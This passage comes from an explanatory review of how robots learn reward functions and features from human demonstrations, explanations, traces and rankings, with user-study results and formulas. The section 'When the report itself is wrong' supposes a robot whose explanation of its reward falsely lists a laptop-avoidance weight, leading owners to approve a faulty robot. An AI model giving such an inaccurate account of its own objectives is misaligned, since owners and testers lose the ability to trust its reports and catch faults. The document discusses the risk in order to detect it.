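In simulation, a robot arm carried coffee past a laptop and a person. The simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five more on request. Asking about the features that the method identified generally led to better rewards than asking about random ones, and the results were close to those from asking about the features the teacher had actually neglected. The gain was small when the neglected feature was height above the table, because paths that did well on the other three features often did well on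 height too.

The researchers also added four irrelevant objects (an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker). GPT-5.2 removed features that a typical person would consider unnecessary, and the method still did as well as or better than asking random questions. Removing these features spares people pointless questions, but someone who cares about an inherited bowl would probably never be asked about it.

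### What happened with real people

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach a physical Franka arm. Before each round, they reminded participants of all four goals: keep the mug upright, keep it close to the table, keep it away from electronics, and keep it away from people. Everyone tried three conditions, in varying order. In one, the robot asked for demonstrations without giving any guidance. In another, it first carried out the path it currently rated best. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. In each condition, participants gave three demonstrations for a robot that had not learned about people and three for one that had not learned about the laptop.

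The researchers combined these with a fixed set of earlier demonstrations, learned a new reward function, and measured how much better or worse the paths chosen with it were, on a scale from 0 (the worst available path) to 1 (the best).

| What the robot provided | Change in reward | Workload score | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| A run of its current path | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
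| The name of the uncertain feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature did significantly better than either alternative (both p < 0.001), but only by about 2 per cent of the scale.

The comparison mixes the effect of explanations with the effect of the special weighting, because only demonstrations given after an explanation received that weighting. The researchers argue that this is fair, since the robot can assume that people attended to the laptop only if it asked them to. But without the weighting, the explained demonstrations changed the reward by −0.017, almost the same as in the other conditions. When all three conditions received the weighting, the one with explanations still did slightly better, but the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183).

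So the study shows that explanations and weighting work well together, but not that the explanation made the demonstrations themselves more useful for learning. The combination may work because the explanation also gives the learning algorithm information about what the person was trying to show. With only 12 participants, the study could also have missed a modest direct benefit.

The explanations did change people's demonstrations. After an explanation, nearly all participants said they had emphasised the named feature, and their demonstrations varied more in the other features. When they watched the robot's path instead, they often picked the wrong feature to emphasise. This is direct evidence for Bobu and colleagues' view that a robot's behaviour seldom reveals why it failed, although participants saw only one run before each set of demonstrations.

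Even when the robot named a feature, participants interpreted it differently. Some took the robot's uncertainty about the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved the mug closer than they had in the other conditions. Others kept it as far away as possible. The mug's average distance from the laptop hardly differed between conditions, but the spread between participants was more than twice as large after an explanation as without guidance. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour. They also suggest asking whether a feature matters before requesting demonstrations of it.

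The workload scores did not differ significantly, perhaps because everyone had to guide the same arm through the same movement three times. A robot that says what it hasn't learned might save people work by needing fewer demonstrations, but the study fixed the number of demonstrations.

People's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them teach a robot. As many participants preferred watching the robot's path as preferred explanations, even though the path led to worse rewards and many misdiagnoses. Those who preferred the path liked having something concrete to repair, while those who preferred explanations liked knowing where to focus.

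### Checking a reward function before use

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, designed a check for faults that demonstrations don't reveal. In their example, a self-driving car has always seen dogs crossing the road with a person. Four reward functions fit this experience equally well:

| The car gets a reward for stopping for | Person with dogs | Dog alone | Plastic bag |
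|---|---|---|---|
| People, ignoring dogs | Stops | May not stop | May not stop |
| People with dogs | Stops | May not stop | May not stop |
| People or dogs (intended) | Stops | Stops | May not stop |
| Any object | Stops | Stops | Stops |

A tester picks a familiar scene, such as a person walking two dogs, and asks the car to explain its reward. The car reports how much each feature contributes. If dogs contribute little, the tester can see that the car might not stop for a dog without a person, even though the data contains no such scene. The tester then rejects the explanation and compares it with one from another reward function that fits the demonstrations. The system updates its estimate and repeats the process until every explanation passes.

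This method is much closer to detection before deployment than a study of prediction is, and Mahmud and colleagues report that it worked in five domains. It depends on a tester who can judge which features should make a situation good or bad. It also treats the tester's judgement as certain and gives zero probability to any reward function that conflicts with it. If the tester approves a plausible but wrong explanation, the system rules out the right reward function.

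The form of the explanation matters too. An explanation of a linear reward can list the weights, which for the coffee robot would be −1 for tilt and 0 for the laptop. A saliency map shows only the absolute size of each weight, so it would be the same for a robot that steers towards laptops (a weight of +1) and one that avoids them (a weight of −1).

Developers need similar checks. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) presents a measure of how accurately a reward function encodes a person's preferences. This measure could flag a bad reward function even if its list of features looks sensible.

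### When the report itself is wrong

If the coffee robot actually gives the laptop a weight of 0 but its report lists −1, the owner will probably approve the robot. Merker and colleagues' study can't show how often this would happen, because the explanation always named the right feature by design. In Huang and colleagues' study, the examples always came from the car's real objective. Neither study measured how many faulty robots people would catch before deployment, or how many they would approve after reading a fluent but false report.

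In Merker and colleagues' method, a wrong explanation would also distort the learning. If the person neglected the laptop but the robot said they had neglected tilt, the algorithm would discount their careful handling of the mug in the original demonstrations and treat their erratic distances from the laptop as deliberate. It would then infer with more confidence that they don't care about the laptop.

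The robot can also fail to ask about something it was never taught. If the laptop stood in the same far corner throughout the demonstrations, its distance from the mug might hardly vary, and the method would probably treat this as a sign of careful attention to the laptop.

An accurate warning can change what people do, as the low value for the cyclist did in Kenny and colleagues' road test. But the test involved only one driver, and the displayed value happened to reveal a real fault.

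Showing a simulated run next to the written report would help people catch some false statements. If the text lists a strong negative weight for the laptop but the mug passes over the keyboard in the simulation, at least one part of the report must be wrong. The owner or an independent tester should choose where the laptop stands, because the run can reveal the fault only in a suitable scene. In Huang and colleagues' study, genuine examples misled participants because they showed only one side of the car's behaviour.

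## What does a robot learn that has no ready word?

The owner of the coffee robot can read "laptop proximity: 0" and object because somebody has already turned the danger into a named feature. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* argues that language is the natural way to specify features because people often define them by meaning, as they do with "electronics". The strongest objection is that some useful features are hard to put into words. People can't ask in words for a feature they can't name, and a robot can't report it to them in words.

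| Case | What words convey | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping a table | "Gentle" or "firm" | How hard to press |
| Folding a shirt together with a robot | "Loose" or "tight" | How far the cloth should sag or stretch |
| Carrying a mug past a laptop | "Not too close" | Where "too close" begins for this person |
| Gripping a glass | "Hold it securely" | Patterns in the joint torques, which people never feel |

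The wiping and folding cases come from *TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026). People notice the difference between a gentle and a firm wipe, so they can show a robot what they want even if they can't describe it exactly. But only the robot has the joint torque information, so people can't learn what it has found just by showing it examples.

### Guiding the arm from strong to weak

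*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) introduced feature traces, which let a person teach a robot a feature it lacks without having to name it. When a person pushes the arm to correct it, the robot estimates how well its existing features explain the push. If they explain it badly, the robot asks for traces. To teach it to keep its distance from a laptop, for example, the person moves the gripper away from the laptop until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this from other directions and heights.

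A network then learns a function φ that gives each state s a value from 0 to 1. It models a comparison between two states as:

**P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))**

Training pushes the feature's value at each state in a trace above its value at every later state. It also pushes the starting points of all traces towards one shared value and the end points towards another. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 ordered pairs. Ten such traces give 7,410, plus 90 pairs of start or end points that should have equal values. The end points also make the feature personal, because someone who stops 20 centimetres from the laptop teaches a different "too close" from someone who stops at 40.

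With ten traces from an expert, most of the learned features closely resembled the true ones. The exception penalised both hitting two objects and passing between them. For such cases, Bobu and colleagues let a trace begin or end where the feature is only partly present, and the teacher supplies a rating. Twelve people with technical backgrounds then gave ten traces for each of three features in a simulator. The features learned from their traces were much more accurate than untrained networks and not significantly worse than those learned from the expert's traces (p = 0.096).

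The method still needed a hint about what kind of feature to learn. The network was hard to train on both the positions and the rotations in the scene, because the two were correlated in the data, so the researchers supplied only one or the other, depending on the feature. Words could provide this hint, much as Masked IRL uses them to select the relevant numbers.

Afterwards, a person can look at a three-dimensional map of gripper positions, coloured by the feature's value. Participants who saw maps of their own features generally thought the robot had learned correctly. A map could show an owner that the danger zone around the laptop is too small, even if the zone has no name. Such a map would be harder to draw for a feature that depends on force or on many joints at once.

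People can't show a robot some preferences by moving it, because those preferences concern things its motion doesn't change. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let people rearrange the scene while the robot's motion stays the same. A push on the arm changes many features at once, whereas an edit to the scene can be explained only by the object that moved. They show that these edits can teach preferences about objects' attributes and relationships that corrections to the robot can't.

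### Judging which movements are alike

A person who can't isolate a feature well enough to trace it may still see that two movements are alike. In SIRL, Bobu and colleagues use such judgements to train an embedding. If someone picks A and B as the most similar of three movements, the loss is:

**loss = max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α, 0) + max(d(B, A) − d(B, C) + α, 0)**

Here d is the squared distance between two movements in the embedding and α is a margin. Suppose α is 1 and each movement is embedded as a single number, with A at 0, B at 0.5 and C at 0.8. The loss is 0.61 + 1.16 = 1.77. Moving C to 2 reduces the loss to 0. The person does not have to explain why A and B belong together.

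Learning such an embedding takes many answers, but they can come from several people. On the simulated arm, an embedding trained from scratch on 100 answers was no better than a random one for learning preferences. It did better only with larger sets of up to 1,000. In the user study, an embedding built from nine participants' answers worked almost as well for learning the tenth person's preferences as one that included the tenth person's answers. The researchers had told all ten which two features mattered, so people with their own ideas about a task might agree less.

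Comparing movements also gets harder when several features change at once. Some participants struggled to trade off just two features, and some judged the same movements differently when they saw them from another camera angle. The robot learns a list of unnamed numbers from these comparisons, and there were hints that the list mixed the two features. A person can inspect it by looking at the movements it places closest to a given one. They can spot a bad match this way, but they can't tell which feature caused it.

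### Ranking videos by preference

In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) apply triplets to camera images by having people rank three videos by preference. If someone ranks A above B and B above C, the method treats B as more similar to A than C is, and it adjusts an image encoder to agree. It then rewards new behaviour according to how closely frames of the new behaviour match those of a preferred video in the encoder's adjusted features.

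The researchers tested this on a real robot arm. They learned a reward from 20 human rankings per task, used it to generate 200 artificial rankings, and fine-tuned the robot's policy on those. The usual alternative learns a reward from the rankings without first aligning the features. The table shows the share of 15 test scenes in which the user approved of the robot's behaviour.

| Preference | Original policy | Direct reward, 20 rankings | Direct reward, 60 rankings | Aligned features, 20 rankings | 100 human rankings, no learned reward |
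|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the cup by its handle | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Hold the fork by its handle and place it gently | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Hold the bag of chips by its edges | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

A difference of 0.1 is only one or two scenes, so the last two columns are close for the cup and the chips. The gain over a direct reward from the same 20 rankings is much larger, and it matters because collecting 200 rankings for one task took the researchers about a day.

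In simulation, the true reward favoured pushing objects to a goal together. With 150 simulated rankings, the aligned features produced a reward that had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the true one. The correlation was 0.03 for R3M, an encoder trained partly on captions. The comparison was uneven because R3M had received no feedback about this preference, but its captions had clearly not supplied the missing feature.

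Heat maps can show a person which image regions most influence the aligned encoder. In simulation, the encoder responded mainly to the objects and the goal, while the direct method also responded to the robot arm and the background. But a heat map that highlights a bag of chips doesn't show whether the encoder is measuring the bag's colour or how the gripper holds it.

These studies provide only indirect evidence about features that have no name, because the researchers needed features they could define in order to measure accuracy, such as height above the table, distance from a laptop, or a grip on a handle. The results show that people can teach such features without words. Nobody tested whether the same people could teach something they were unable to describe, such as comfort, which would also be much harder to score.

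### Steps that a robot finds in its own data

*HiMaCon* (2025) describes a way to find concepts in demonstrations without any human labels. An encoder receives the camera images and the robot's own measurements, such as gripper position, and assigns a list of numbers to each moment. Two training tasks shape these numbers:

- A second network must reconstruct all the sensor data from the concept and a random part of the data, so the concept has to capture how sight and body position go together.
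- A third network must predict what the sensors will register at the end of the current step, so the concept has to carry information about where the movement is heading.

The system finds the steps by comparing concepts over time. It measures the distance between two concepts as the angle between them divided by 180 degrees, and a step lasts as long as every two concepts in it are closer than a threshold. Suppose five moments have concepts at 0, 10, 20, 80 and 90 degrees. A threshold of 0.2, or 36 degrees, gives two steps, and a threshold of 0.6, or 108 degrees, gives one. Training uses random thresholds, so the same concepts have to describe both short actions and long stretches of a task.

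The researchers then trained policies to predict the concept along with the action. On LIBERO's 90 tasks, this raised one kind of policy's success rate from 46.6 to 74.8 per cent and another's from 75.1 to 89.6 per cent. With concepts from a competing method that used written labels for elementary motions, the success rates were 66.8 and 82.7 per cent. When the encoder received only the camera images, without the robot's body measurements, they were 70.1 and 84.3 per cent. On a real robot that put cups into containers, the success rate with new arrangements rose from 53.3 to 73.3 per cent.

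To relate the concepts to human ideas, the researchers divided demonstrations of three tasks into steps such as "reach the top drawer" and compared the concepts within and between steps. Concepts from the same step were the most alike on average, even when the researchers merged steps into broader groups. One segment the system found in a drawer task corresponded to "pull drawer open".

This is good evidence that the concepts contain some information about familiar steps, but because the researchers chose the human categories first, the comparison can't show how much of each concept falls outside those categories. The concepts also matched forward and backward motion less accurately than other directions. The policy predicts its action alongside the concept, not from it, so even a perfect name for the concept would not fully explain the action.

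### Does a machine's concept need a new word?

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people should coin words for what machines have learned. Its premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, so some machine concepts have no human counterpart, and others that seem familiar may differ from the human ones. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol, and the general idea behind that move remains unknown. In chess, by contrast, researchers extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, so people can learn at least some concepts that are foreign to them.

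A new word for a concept that has no ready name would give people a short way to refer to it and combine it with other concepts. It would also prompt them to find out what the concept means, whereas someone who sees a direction in a robot's network labelled "pinch grasp" will expect it to mean what they mean by a pinch grasp.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that people may always be able to describe a new idea by combining existing words, but they expect such descriptions to be long and awkward. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form the word "houseboat".

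The reply is stronger for someone who only has to approve a household robot. "The mug passes over the laptop" gives the owner the information they need, whatever concept produced the path. An engineer tracing one fault through many robots has more use for a special term. Ordinary words can still mislead the owner if they are true only in the scenes tested. "Grips glasses securely" may be true of every dry glass but not of a wet one. In that case, a trial with a wet glass would help the owner more than a new word for the torque pattern.

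Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested new words in Gemma, a small language model. They added a word to its vocabulary, left the rest of the model unchanged, and trained only the numbers that represent the word, using examples such as one-sentence answers. They then asked Gemma what the word meant and used its description in place of the word. Across seven concepts, the new words closed 92 per cent of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the target. The model's long descriptions closed 83 per cent, and its best single-word synonyms closed 39 per cent.

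On average, ordinary language did nearly as well as new words, provided that the description could be long. But for a concept that made the model use the word "like" very often, the description closed only 32 per cent of the gap, while the new word closed all of it. All seven concepts had simple English names, so these results provide little evidence about concepts that people lack.

In the same experiments, some descriptions worked for machines but not for people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking it for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened the answers of another model, Gemini. A robot could likewise describe a feature in words that reliably change its behaviour but mean something else to its owner. Someone therefore has to check how people understand a description as well as test it on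 the robot.

### One phrase, several meanings

People can also interpret the same language differently. Participants in Merker and colleagues' study, for instance, responded in opposite ways to the same message about distance to the laptop. They may have agreed on what "distance" means but disagreed about what the robot was asking for, so their responses are stronger evidence of different interpretations of the message than of the word. Labels in training data raise a similar problem. Robledo and colleagues point out that several recordings may all be labeled "closing the door forcefully" even if the force varies.

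Researchers could test this more directly with feature traces, by asking many people to show where "too close to the laptop" begins and comparing where they stop. The feature-trace study could not settle this because the researchers had defined the features for its 12 participants, using a radius of 0.3 metres around the laptop.

### Words for the name, examples for the meaning

If a word leaves the amount open, examples can fill it in. Three recent methods divide the work differently:

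| Method | What words supply | What examples supply |
|---|---|---|
| FLEX | Which features matter and how broad they are | The weight of each feature |
| QuickLAP | Which features a correction concerns, and a suggested change to their weights | A physical correction to the robot's path |
| TacStyle | Names for the two ends of a scale, and later requests | The order and spacing of everything in between |

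In FLEX's sample code, the closeness feature is 0 beyond a distance of 0.4. Demonstrations change only the feature's weight, so they can't teach the robot to stay farther away than that. A few feature traces could move the boundary, and the owner would then have both a name for the feature and a map of what it covers.

*QuickLAP* (2025) uses what a person says while pushing a robot's arm to interpret the push. Someone who pushes the arm away from a laptop may also raise and tilt the mug it is holding. If they say "not so close to the laptop" as they push, a language model marks laptop distance as the relevant feature. It also suggests how much to change that feature's weight and rates how precisely the words specify the change, so a vague remark can count for less than an exact one.

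TacStyle handles the pressure of a wipe and the tightness of a folded shirt. An encoder turns each demonstration into a style value z, and training adds a penalty for each pair of demonstrations i and j:

**penalty = (|zᵢ − zⱼ| − β × difference between the movements)²**

The factor β is learned. The penalty spaces the values so that equal steps in z produce equal changes in movement. Only the two extremes need labels, such as "gentle" and "firm". If these are at 0 and 1 and the last wipe was at 0.4, a language model might respond to "a bit more pressure" by choosing 0.5. The training sets contained only 30 simulated wipes at five heights and 15 real folds at three levels of tightness. Robledo and colleagues report that the robot matched the preferred behaviour more precisely than a policy trained directly on language labels.

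An owner can read the result as a position on a scale between two familiar words, and a trial wipe at each end of the scale would show what those words mean on this robot. But TacStyle measures the difference between two movements as the average distance between the robot's sensor readings, so a fold halfway along the scale may not feel halfway between loose and tight to the person holding the other end of the shirt.
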